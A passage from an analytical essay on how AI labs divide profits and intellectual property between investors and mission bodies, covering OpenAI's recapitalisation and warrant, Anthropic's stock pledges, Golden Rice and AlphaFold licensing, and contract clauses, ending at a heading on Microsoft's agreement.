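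It probably did have such costs, and they would have grown with the amount of money OpenAI needed. Each new round puts more investors ahead of the nonprofit, even if their caps are low. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If those investors had accepted a 5x cap and been paid first, they could have taken $610 billion before the nonprofit received any surplus. A cap of this kind suits a lab that raises a fairly small sum and then succeeds enormously, but it is much less valuable to the mission body if the lab has to raise more than $100 billion at a time.

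OpenAI removed the cap but kept the nonprofit in control, and investors still provided the $122 billion. This suggests they cared more about the limit on their profits, or about holding ordinary shares, than about who formally appoints the board. They may also have concluded from Altman's return in 2023 that the nonprofit's formal control posed little threat to them.

### What the nonprofit got instead

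OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 replaced profit-sharing units, as Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati call them in *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*, with ordinary stock. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the recapitalisation before it closed, and the company was worth about $500 billion at closing.

| Holder | Share at closing | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
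| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft's stake was already worth more than the $92 billion it had aimed for in 2023, and nothing now limits its further growth.

The Foundation's percentage shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to others. In March 2026, new investors bought about a seventh of the company, which was worth $852 billion after the round. If the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares, its stake would have fallen from 26% to roughly 22%, before counting any other new shares. The stake's value would still have risen, to about $190 billion, because the company was worth much more.

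One advantage of the new arrangement is that the Foundation does not have to wait for investors to reach their caps. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. So far the Foundation has spent only a small part of this. Its grants for 2025 were about $41 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. Over eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion of grants and has paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

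### The warrant

The warrant is meant to give the Foundation back some of the very large gains if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price. The further the share price is above the set price when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives.

An invented example shows how this would usually work. Suppose the shares cost $100 today and the warrant covers 100 million shares at $1,000 each. If the price after 15 years is $900, the Foundation gets nothing. If it is $2,000, the Foundation can buy $200 billion worth of shares for $100 billion, and it could take the $100 billion difference as 50 million shares. At $4,000, the difference would be worth 75 million shares.

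OpenAI's description of the real warrant omits the number of shares it covers, which is needed to assess it. It also leaves out what happens if another company buys OpenAI before the 15 years are up, and whether the Foundation's own directors could agree to weaken the terms. The tax filing values the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $140.2 billion for the shares it already held. The $26.8 billion is an estimate of what the rights were worth at the time, so it doesn't show how much the Foundation would receive in an extreme success.

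The wording of the trigger also matters. Taylor's announcement refers to a "valuation milestone", while OpenAI's fuller description refers to the share price. The share-price test is harder to meet because a company can become ten times as valuable partly by selling new shares. If OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $5 trillion while its number of shares grew by 20%, the share price would rise only about eightfold and the warrant would pay nothing.

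### Whether it was a fair trade

Critics thought the nonprofit had sold its claim for too little money. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The reasoning was that it had owned most of the value in scenarios where AGI goes well and OpenAI makes trillions. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz wrote that the nonprofit had previously held "the bulk of the profit interests" in the company.

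A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the same essay replied that the restructuring would let OpenAI expand faster, so the nonprofit might be getting a smaller share of a more valuable company. Without the terms of the warrant, it is hard to tell whether the nonprofit would be better or worse off. The new share was better than the earlier offer, for which Not For Private Gain cites a rumoured $30 billion.

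The disagreement depends on how likely a very large payout is. In the worked example, the company pays out either $150 billion or $5 trillion. With a fixed cap, the nonprofit's claim on the surplus is worth more on average than a flat 26% if the chance of the $5 trillion payout is above about 1.1%. Many people at OpenAI would presumably have put the chance higher. On these assumptions, Mowshowitz is right that the flat share was a poor exchange.

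But the conclusion reverses if the caps really were growing by 20% a year and the money took twenty years to arrive, because the nonprofit would then have received nothing in either future. The conclusion also weakens with every large round of new investment. A charity that expected its claim to shrink like this could sensibly accept shares instead. The public cannot check whether the nonprofit was in this position, because OpenAI has not published the caps it removed.

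### Weiss's case against caps

OpenAI introduced its cap because it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and hoped that investors and employees with limited upside would put less pressure on the company to maximise profit. Weiss is sceptical mainly about the effect on incentives, because investors have other ways to benefit and a cap can change their attitude to risk in unhelpful ways.

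Large technology companies often invest in AI labs for strategic reasons, such as early access to the technology, a chance to hire the staff, or a customer for their own products. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture capital arms in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, although this slightly overstates their role because it includes other investors' contributions to those deals. A cap on dividends gives a cloud provider no reason to slow down if it mostly wants the next model for its own products.

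Investors can also trade with the lab. Weiss mentions reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Altman had an interest, including the fusion startup Helion. Even on fair terms, such deals let a person profit from the lab's growth in a way the cap does not limit. Another route is for a technology company to hire a startup's staff and license its technology without buying the company, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly did with Adept AI, Character.AI and Inflection respectively.

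Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is probably the clearest example. Alongside its equity, Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, which OpenAI owes whether or not it makes a profit. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* reported that a renegotiation in April 2026 limited these payments to $38 billion in total and would save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030. Without the limit, the revenue share might therefore have been worth around $135 billion, comparable to Microsoft's entire stake at the recapitalisation. The renegotiation came six months after the cap on Microsoft's equity was removed in 2025.

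### How a cap changes attitudes to risk

Weiss points out that an investor who has nearly reached a cap is like a lender, with little to gain if the company does better and plenty to lose if it does worse. Such an investor might oppose a safety measure even if it would make the company more valuable on average.

In Weiss's example, two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million, and one of them has a cap of $50 million. The managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million by costing more than it saves. The uncapped investor would gain $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. The capped investor cannot benefit from the good outcome, would lose $2.5 million on average, and opposes the feature unless persuaded by concern for other people.

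The arithmetic is right, but the capped investor opposes the feature because it is a gamble, not because it concerns safety. The same investor would also oppose a rushed launch with the same odds. Much safety work is closer to insurance, which has a certain cost and makes a disaster less likely. Suppose instead that the company has a 90% chance of being worth $120 million and a 10% chance of being destroyed by an accident, and that a safety feature would remove the risk but leave the company worth $105 million.

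| Expected payout to a half-owner | No cap | $50 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss's example, without the feature | $50 million | $50 million |
| Weiss's example, with the feature | $52.5 million | $47.5 million |
| Accident example, without the feature | $54 million | $45 million |
| Accident example, with the feature | $52.5 million | $50 million |

In the accident example the investors' preferences reverse, so the uncapped investor would rather take the risk and the capped investor wants the feature. A cap that is close to binding should therefore help if the main worry is that labs will risk large accidents. Weiss has a stronger argument about caps that are far too high or far too low. An investor with a $500 million cap in these examples behaves as if there were no cap. One with a $5 million cap is indifferent to the feature in Weiss's example, so even a slight concern for the public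 could decide the choice.

A cap's other purpose is to settle who owns an extreme success, and none of this affects it. In the $5 trillion example, investors' motives don't change who gets the $4.8 trillion above their limit, as long as the contract survives and covers the side channels. As Weiss observes, investors' reported pressure to remove OpenAI's caps suggests that the caps mattered, though critics sometimes dismissed them as too high to matter. But a cap becomes most valuable to the mission body just when investors have the most to gain from renegotiating it. A founder who wants a cap to last should let the mission body veto any change to the multiple, the growth rate or the definition of a return. The people exercising that veto should hold no capped interests.

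### Giving without a cap

A lab can also promise the public a share of its profits without capping what investors can earn. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would commit to donate part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to the world economy. For example, a company might promise 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion, and a company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe $160 billion.

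A promise like this costs a company nothing unless it becomes richer than any company in history, so investors have little reason to object to it early on. It also applies to the company's profits as a whole, so the company doesn't need to negotiate a cap with each investor. But it produces no money in ordinary outcomes, and a lab that spends nearly all its revenue on computing could become very powerful without reporting much profit.

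Anthropic's approach is instead based on gifts of stock. In October 2026, the company pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches donations of equity by its employees, about half of whom take part. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that these commitments together cover roughly 20% of the company's shares.

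The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, as of 30 September. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, those were worth about $165 billion. The founders' part is 80% of that, or $132 billion, which is nearly the same as the OpenAI Foundation's stake at the recapitalisation. The company's own 5% was worth up to about $88 billion.

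The fund could also receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's valuation past certain baselines, if the board agrees, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. The fund's eventual size depends heavily on how these steps are counted. If each step is 50% above the last, a tenfold rise in valuation contains five full steps and would bring the fund to 15% of the shares. If each step is half of the original valuation, the same rise contains eighteen steps and would bring the fund to 41%. If the board approves none of these additions, the fund would stay at 5%.

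| Arrangement | When money becomes available | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Profit cap, investors first | After investors reach their caps | Investors and employees |
| Flat stake for a nonprofit | As soon as it can sell shares or collect dividends | All other shareholders |
| Windfall clause | In any year of extremely high profits | All shareholders |
| Anthropic's fund | When the company decides to give | All shareholders |
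| Anthropic founders' pledge | When the founders decide to give | The founders |

Anthropic's arrangement gives the public much more than a cap would if the company is modestly successful, but much less if its success is extreme. If 20% of the shares went to public purposes and the company paid out $5 trillion, the public would get $1 trillion, compared with $4.8 trillion under the illustrative fixed cap.

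The arrangement also leaves Anthropic and its founders in charge of the giving. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the fund's shares stay within the company until the fund gives away the shares or their proceeds. When Anthropic announced the fund, it still needed stockholders' approval and had not finished designing the fund's governance, but it ruled out using the fund's equity for political donations or lobbying.

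These pledges also don't give anyone much reason to care less about the share price. Founders who keep 20% of $165 billion still have $33 billion at stake, and those who sincerely want to do good with the other 80% have another reason to want the company to grow.

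## Dividing the intellectual property between business and mission

Shares and pledges can bring a mission body money, but it needs rights in the technology to study a model or stop someone else from running one. A lab and its mission body can divide those rights in four main ways, and some of the best examples come from browsers, rice and medicine rather than AI labs.

| Design | Example | Who gains most | How it tends to fail |
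|---|---|---|---|
| The company owns everything and gives the mission body access | OpenAI and its Foundation | The company, which can raise money against all it owns | The mission body barely uses its access |
| The mission body owns, and licenses the company | Mozilla's trademarks | The mission body, if the company cannot do without what it owns | The mission body needs the company's money too much to withhold the licence |
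| They divide the rights by user, place or purpose | Golden Rice, global access terms, AlphaFold 3 | Users who could not have paid | The boundary is hard to police, or the most important use falls outside it |
| The company releases its safety tools and keeps its models | Anthropic's Petri | Outside researchers and other labs | Many tools do little without the models |

### The company owns, and the mission body has access

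OpenAI's operating company holds the technology and gives the OpenAI Foundation access to it. The main public source for the terms is paragraph 13 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. It provides for a separate "Support and Services Agreement" between the two bodies, under which:

- the company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission, free of charge;
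- arrangements for sharing research and intellectual property must preserve the value of that property;
- if the two bodies disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides;
- nobody can end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

The right is broad. The paragraph's examples include advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, operational support and the company's employees, and the list is explicitly incomplete. But the right gives the Foundation access without transferring ownership. The paragraph doesn't mention model weights, and it places AI models under "products and platforms", next to the interfaces that ordinary customers use. The company could therefore argue that a free account is enough. The Foundation could reply that weights are intellectual property, which the paragraph also covers. The paragraph doesn't expressly allow the Foundation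 to modify a model, publish what it learns or pass its access on to a university.

The Foundation's access to research and intellectual property must be "designed to preserve the value" of that property. Read narrowly, this only means that the Foundation must keep secrets, but read broadly, it could let the company resist any use that costs it money. Suppose the Foundation's researchers found that one of OpenAI's training methods made models more honest, and wanted every lab to have it. Publication would destroy a trade secret, so the company would have a good argument for refusing. This requirement doesn't apply to staff, so the Foundation has a stronger claim to borrow researchers than to publish their work.

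The board's final say is the most unusual term, because in most contracts a court or arbitrator would settle such a dispute. If the Foundation asked for 50 safety researchers for a year, at a hypothetical $1 million each, the request would cost $50 million. That is about 0.1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which a report that appeared alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put at about $50 billion. The company would struggle to call that unreasonable. It is less clear who would win a dispute about publication. The board has the final say on which services and resources the mission needs, but the paragraph doesn't extend that to whether an arrangement preserves the value of the property.

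Most of the people with the final say are also directors of the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the year after the recapitalisation, counts nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. This overlap also weakens the protection against termination. The protection would stop a hostile management from cancelling the agreement, but directors who serve on both boards could agree to narrow it.

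There is very little public evidence that the Foundation has used these rights. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, because the agreement is not public and the nonprofit appeared to have no staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The rating partly reflects this secrecy, and the company may have provided help that outsiders can't see. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and a grantmaker has little use for weights or unpublished research.

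The Foundation's public actions fit Taylor's description. In September 2026, Mahajan and Trefethen announced more than $125 million of its grants for scientific datasets that researchers can share, in *Public Data for Health* (2026). The Foundation has also hired people from OpenAI, such as Anna Makanju, a former vice president, but they are not staff on loan. When OpenAI decided to give 100,000 academics free use of its advanced models through 2027, the company ran the programme itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

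Critics and OpenAI also seem to disagree about what the access is for. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats paragraph 13 as part of the nonprofit's control over the company, which would include a right to see what the company is doing. If the Foundation follows Taylor's description, the access is mostly for supporting philanthropy.

The nonprofit's history suggests why a right like this might go unused. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it created the for-profit business. Of the $7.67 million the OpenAI Foundation reported spending on its programmes in 2024, $7.61 million went to grants. Once the researchers work for the company, the mission body has few people who would know what to ask for. A founder who chooses this design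 should give the mission body a small technical staff from the start, and should publish the agreement or at least an annual list of what the mission body requested and received.

### The mission body owns, and the company has a licence

The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation created the Mozilla Corporation in 2005 to develop the Firefox browser. The foundation kept the trademarks, and the corporation pays royalties to use them. Firefox is open source, so anyone may copy its code, but the trademarks prevent rivals from using its name.

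A trademark can be worth enforcing, but it controls only the use of a name. In 2006 Mozilla objected when Debian, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, shipped an altered Firefox under the Firefox name. Debian renamed its browser Iceweasel and kept that name for about ten years, and its users lost only the brand. Similarly, a mission body that owned the name "ChatGPT" could stop a company from selling a chatbot under that name, but not from running the same model under another.

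US trademark law also gives the owner a reason to supervise, because an owner who lets others use a mark without controlling the quality of their products can lose the mark. A mission body could therefore insist on inspecting a lab's products as a normal condition of the licence, and the quality checks could include safety testing.

The Mozilla Foundation's threat to withdraw the trademark licence is credible only in an extreme case, because doing so would damage its own main source of income. Mozilla has long earned most of its revenue from a deal that makes Google the default search engine in Firefox, and this money passes through the corporation. The Foundation can also already replace the corporation's directors, because it owns all of the shares. The licence would matter much more if the Foundation sold its shares or lost control of the corporation.

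A mission body could own an AI lab's weights and code, instead of its name, and license them to the company. This would be a far stronger position, because the company would have nothing to sell without the licence. But the mission body would also need to own each new model. Since the company's employees would train these models, the contract would have to assign them to the mission body automatically, before anyone knew what they could do or were worth. If the mission body were a US charity, it would have to charge a fair price for the licence, because it may not hand valuable property to private investors for a token sum. Investors would worry that the company could lose its only product when the licence came up for renewal, and would probably pay less for their shares or refuse to buy them.

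### Dividing the rights by user, place or purpose

Golden Rice is the best-known attempt to separate a technology's commercial value from its humanitarian use. It is a genetically modified rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Krattiger and Potrykus (2007), in *Golden Rice*, say that 250,000 children go blind each year from lack of vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer invented the rice at universities in Switzerland and Germany, using methods on which many others held patents. According to a presentation by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, there are at least 46 families of related patents with at least 31 owners.

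The inventors solved this problem in 2000 by giving the commercial rights to the company Zeneca, which soon became part of Syngenta. Zeneca obtained free humanitarian use of patents from other companies, including Bayer and Monsanto, and licensed the whole bundle back through the inventors. Public rice-breeding institutes then received licences on these terms:

- Farmers in developing countries who earn less than $10,000 a year from farming pay no fee for the technology. They may save seed and sell their harvest.
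- Some licensees, such as the International Rice Research Institute, may license others.
- Nobody may export the rice except to another licensee.
- Humanitarian users receive any improvements on the same terms, and Syngenta receives the commercial rights to them.

Syngenta gave up very little, because farmers this poor were unlikely to become profitable customers. Besides permission, the public institutes received the better versions of the rice that Syngenta's scientists developed, which the company passed on because of the clause on improvements. Without that clause, the institutes could have been left with an early prototype. Syngenta's own share turned out to be worth little. Ag-West Bio, a Canadian industry group, says Syngenta's commercial interest ended in 2005, although Krattiger and Potrykus wrote in 2007 that the company still held the rights but had no plans to use them.

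Critics thought the inventors had made a bad bargain. The ETC Group, which campaigns on corporate control of technology, argued that most of the patents had little relevance to the project and that publicly funded scientists had surrendered exclusive rights because of an empty threat. Krattiger and Potrykus partly agree, saying that few if any of the patents applied in the developing countries that needed the rice. But they also call Syngenta's technical help essential, since universities are not set up to develop products. The inventors may have given up too much for the patents and still benefited from the partnership. Potrykus was a party to the deal, so that judgment may be somewhat biased.

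The income ceiling raises practical problems. GMWatch, a group that opposes genetically modified crops, asks in *Golden Rice is a Syngenta product and can be marketed for profit* whether the limit applies to one farmer or a whole family, who would check it, and what a farmer who exceeded it would owe. These are reasonable questions about any licence that depends on income. With inflation at 3% a year, a fixed ceiling of $10,000 would also lose half its purchasing power in about 23 years. EcoNexus (2003), another critical group, wanted all the licences published, which would have let outsiders see how the parties had handled these details.

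AI companies already use similar ceilings. Stability AI's 2024 community licence lets individuals and businesses use its image models for free if their annual revenue is below $1 million. A business's accounts are much easier to check than a subsistence farmer's income, so this kind of ceiling may work better in software than it did in farming.

The Golden Rice licence worked as intended, but the rice has reached few people. Krattiger and Potrykus wrote that patents had not delayed the project by a single day. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of sustained government support, followed by burdensome regulation, the limited capacity of national research institutes and difficulty distributing seed. According to GMWatch's *GM golden rice could save a million kids a year*, the Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, farmers planted limited amounts, and a court stopped them in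 2024. The case is good evidence that a company and a mission body can divide rights cleanly, but it gives little reason to expect that the division will deliver the benefit.

Charitable investors in medicine use a related method called global access terms. The Gates Foundation, for example, buys shares in a biotechnology company, and in return the company promises to make products from the funded research available at an affordable price in poor countries, while keeping the profitable markets for itself. Such agreements commonly let the foundation sell its shares back to the company, or take a licence to the funded work, if the company breaks its promise. These remedies help enforce the promise, although a company in serious trouble may not have the cash to buy back the shares.

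One of these investments also shows why the agreement must describe its purpose carefully. In September 2019 the Gates Foundation invested $55 million in the German company BioNTech to develop treatments and vaccines for HIV and tuberculosis. Within about 15 months BioNTech was selling one of the most profitable vaccines in history, against COVID-19, a disease nobody had identified when the parties signed. An access promise limited to named diseases will not cover a discovery like this, but the investor would have to offer much more for a promise that covers the company's whole technology.

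AlphaFold 3 is an example from AI of dividing intellectual property by type of user. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind published it in May 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Isomorphic had already signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could bring it nearly $3 billion. At first, academics could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website with a daily limit, and many scientists protested that they couldn't check or build on a model without its code. In November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code and let academics apply for the weights. They may not use the weights commercially or train competing models on the results.

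This gave researchers something valuable and did little harm to Isomorphic's business. But competitors soon made the boundary less important. In the same month, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model with similar accuracy that companies may use freely. A licence can reserve a commercial market only while nobody else can build an equivalent model, so Isomorphic's advantage now depends more on its staff, data and later models.

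The AlphaFold arrangement also has no mission body to defend the academics' share. DeepMind allowed commercial use of AlphaFold 2 but set stricter terms for AlphaFold 3, and nobody outside Alphabet had a right to object. Anyone judging such a split should ask who can change the terms for the next model, as well as who may use the current one.

### Open safety tools and closed models

A lab can also give away its safety work and keep everything else. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to hold long test conversations with another and a third to score the results for behaviour such as deception. Anyone, including Anthropic's competitors, may use and alter the code. Anthropic loses little because customers pay for its models, not its tests, and it benefits if other labs have fewer accidents.

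This design is hard to reverse. Anthropic could stop updating Petri, but could not take back the copies others already have. Because the rights belong to everyone, the mission body doesn't need to enforce a division of rights or win a dispute with the company. This is a considerable advantage for a small organisation with no money for lawyers.

How useful the tools are to outsiders depends on the access they require. Petri only needs to exchange messages with a model, so outsiders can use it on any model with a public service. Tools that trace a model's internal calculations need its weights, so outsiders can use them on open models but not on the strongest closed ones. A lab that keeps its weights private could therefore release all its interpretability tools and still be the only organisation able to use them on its own models.

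The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a safety tool. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour, partly to make AI systems do what people want. It later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A company that has promised to release its safety research has a strong reason to stop classifying a method like this as safety research once it becomes valuable. Automated attack tools raise the opposite problem, because publishing them could help attackers more than defenders. Someone outside the sales team should therefore decide what a promise to publish covers, and the promise should allow that person to withhold dangerous material.

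### Why it matters who owns what the contract leaves out

Ownership matters largely because a contract can't list every future model and specify who may use it for what. *The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) examines what happens when parties can't write such a contract because nobody can describe an invention before it is made.

Their model has a research unit that invents things and a customer that can use them. Both can contribute something that makes success more likely, but a contract can't specify these contributions, only who will own the result. If the customer owns the invention, it can use it without paying the research unit anything more, so the unit has no financial reason to work hard. If the research unit owns it, the customer has to bargain for a licence, and the two split the value. The unit then has a reason to work hard, but the customer has less reason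 to contribute because it expects only half the value.

In a hypothetical example, a successful invention is worth $100 million. Hard work by the research unit costs it the equivalent of $6 million and adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success. The customer's contribution costs $16 million and adds 30 points. If neither contributes, the project fails.

| | Customer owns | Research unit owns |
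|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Customer only | Research unit only |
| Chance of success | 30% | 24% |
| Customer's expected gain | $14 million | $12 million |
| Research unit's expected gain | $0 | $6 million |
| Total expected gain | $14 million | $18 million |

The total is higher when the research unit owns the invention. But the customer is $2 million better off owning it, so a customer who can dictate the terms will insist on owning it. The research unit would be willing to pay $2 million for ownership, but it can't if it has no cash. Aghion and Tirole conclude that ownership can end up with the wrong party just because that party has the money.

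This is a fairly good description of a poor nonprofit lab negotiating with rich investors. The model also explains why investors dislike a mission body owning the technology, since they would have to bargain for a licence after investing. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or dishonest.

The model covers only money, but a mission body has other reasons to want ownership. When a use comes up that the contract doesn't cover, the owner normally decides. A contract written in 2019, for example, could hardly have covered agents that work for days without supervision. If the company owned the models, the mission body could object to such agents only if a clause happened to cover them. But if the mission body owned the models and had licensed only particular uses, the company would need its permission first.

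Aghion and Tirole also show that the parties can sometimes do better by dividing ownership, with each invention going to the side whose contribution matters more. If the mission body has researchers who develop safety methods, this favours giving those methods to the mission body and commercial products to the company. The parties still have to specify in advance which inventions belong in which group, and the history of human feedback suggests they will sometimes guess wrong.

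### The clauses that decide whether a split holds

Eight clauses matter most for closing these gaps. The table compares wording that sounds adequate with wording that would better protect a mission body.

| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | "For research purposes" | For testing, studying and publishing on the safety of any model |
| Exclusivity | The company has an exclusive licence | The licence is exclusive, except that the mission body keeps its own right of use |
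| Sublicensing | No mention | The mission body may pass its rights to universities and testers that meet set security standards |
| Improvements | "The model" | The model and every later model that the company or its affiliates train |
| Term | Five years, renewable if both sides agree | Until the mission body agrees in writing to end it |
| Insolvency | Access through the company's own service | An independent custodian also keeps a copy of the weights and code |
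| Change of control | The company may not assign the contract | The same ban covers mergers and the sale of most of the votes |
| Takeover right | "If the company abandons its mission" | If an arbiter finds that one of several listed events has happened |

Owners may not expect that granting an exclusive licence usually means giving up their own right to use the technology in the field it covers. A mission body that owned a lab's models and licensed them exclusively to the company for all purposes could need the company's permission to test them.

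A mission body with few staff especially needs the right to sublicense, because it will usually have to work through other people. The Golden Rice inventors, for example, could not have bred the trait into local varieties across Asia by themselves, so they depended on public institutes. Under paragraph 13, the OpenAI Foundation can ask for access to support its mission, but it would have to argue that letting a university use that access counts as supporting the mission.

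The clause on improvements is probably the most important for AI, because models go out of date so quickly that a licence for one may be worth little after two years. "Improvements" is also a poor term, because a company may train its next model from scratch, or on the old model's answers, and then claim that the result is new. The contract should cover every model the company trains, whether or not it derives from an earlier one. It should also cover affiliates, so that the company can't avoid the clause by moving the work to a sister company.

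Rights to different parts of the technology can reasonably end on different dates. In the 2025 agreement described by OpenAI, for instance, Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods were due to end by 2030 and its rights to models in 2032. A mission body should be wary of any fixed date, because the most capable and most dangerous models will probably come last.

If a US company that owns the technology goes bankrupt, it can drop many of its contracts, but section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets licensees keep using its patents, copyrights and trade secrets, though without a right to updates or support. A mission body with a licence and its own copy of the weights would therefore keep a working model that slowly became obsolete. One that relied on the company's servers and borrowed staff would probably keep nothing, because the section doesn't protect services. This is the strongest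 practical reason to put a copy with a custodian. If the mission body owns the technology and the company goes bankrupt, the mission body probably can't reclaim it at once, because US law generally overrides clauses that end a contract merely because one side is bankrupt. But the company usually can't transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence to a buyer without the mission body's consent.

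A ban on assigning the contract may not stop a buyer from acquiring the whole company. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a merger which left the acquired company in existence did not assign its contracts. The company still held the same licence under its new owner. The clause therefore also has to cover changes in who controls the company. The OpenAI Foundation is partly protected by its separate veto over a sale of the company or its material assets.

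A takeover right lets the mission body step in if the company abandons the purpose. The US government has had a similar power since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal money. If an owner fails to make such an invention available to the public, the funding agency can order it to license others. No agency used this power in its first four decades, despite several petitions about expensive medicines. Using it required officials to make a contested judgment about whether the owner had done enough, and it was always easier to leave the power unused.

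A takeover right therefore works better if the events that trigger it are easy to observe and someone else has to act on them. A founder might write:

> If the arbiter finds that the company has removed the public benefit from its charter, or has released a model without the tests in Schedule 1 and has not withdrawn it within 30 days, the company's right to use the models ends. The custodian will then deliver the current weights, code and training records to the foundation.

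The clause has to end the company's rights as well as deliver a copy of the models. Otherwise two organisations would be running them, including the company that had just broken its promise. Only a mission body that owns the models, or becomes their owner when the arbiter rules, can reliably enforce this. The clause is so severe that a foundation might hesitate to use it, much as the Mozilla Foundation would hesitate to withdraw the Firefox name. Smaller penalties, such as a pause on new releases, would be more believable for smaller breaches.

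### Whether a general-purpose model can be divided at all

A seed or a drug has a fairly narrow use, so the parties can give one market to a company and another to a charity. A general-purpose AI model doesn't have separate markets in this sense, because the same weights can write advertisements, tutor children and look for weaknesses in software. If a mission body has the rights for "education" and a company has the rights for "business", both will want the model for corporate training courses. Sceptics of IP splits add that a legal right to a model is worth little to an organisation without the weights, the computing power or the people to use it.

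The objection to dividing rights by field is mostly right, but it applies less to dividing them by user. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows who its customers are and can give them different terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that opened GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to vetted developers and US government partners working on defence against biological threats. OpenAI's free access for academics also depends on who the user is rather than on the subject. OpenAI chose these divisions itself, so a mission body would need a contract to make them last.

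The rights to a general-purpose model may be easier to divide by what people do with the weights than by subject. Selling answers from a model, inspecting it, publishing research about it, training a successor and giving a copy to an outsider are separate acts, whatever subject the model is used for. A company could have the exclusive right to sell access, while the mission body had the right to inspect every model and publish its findings, and both would have to agree before anyone else received the weights. Lawyers would still find borderline cases, but far fewer than if they had to separate education from business.

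The amount of computing power a mission body needs depends heavily on what it wants to do. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory across its chips, so it could hold the model with a little room to spare. A foundation with a few million dollars could run such a model for tests and study its internal workings, but it could not serve hundreds of millions of users, let alone train a competitive successor. Rights to inspect are therefore useful to a fairly small mission body, while a right to take over the business is of little use without a source of money and a supplier of computing.

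Staff are the harder problem, because no licence can make people work for the mission body. During the 2023 dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the board might have kept the models but lost nearly everyone who knew how to improve them. Golden Rice similarly depended on Syngenta's scientists, even after the patents were no longer a problem.

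A contract can at least make it easier for people to choose the mission body. Most employers in California already can't ban staff from joining a competitor, but a researcher who leaves still has to keep the company's secrets. The company could agree in advance not to enforce that duty against anyone who moves to the mission body and uses what they know for its purpose. It could also let their shares continue to vest, so that they wouldn't have to give up a large sum to move.

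## How a commercial partner's licence can defeat the mission

A mission body can only control rights the lab has not already granted to others. Suppose that in 2028 the OpenAI Foundation decides that one of OpenAI's models is too dangerous to sell. The Foundation can tell the operating company to withdraw the model, and can replace any director who refuses. But Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models that runs through 2032. Unless the contract lets OpenAI recall a model, Microsoft could keep selling it through its cloud service, Azure, and replacing OpenAI's directors would not change that contract.

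Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has a right of recall, because the full contract is not public. But the two companies have announced its main terms several times since 2019, and leaks and court testimony have revealed some of the others.

### The agreement, version by version

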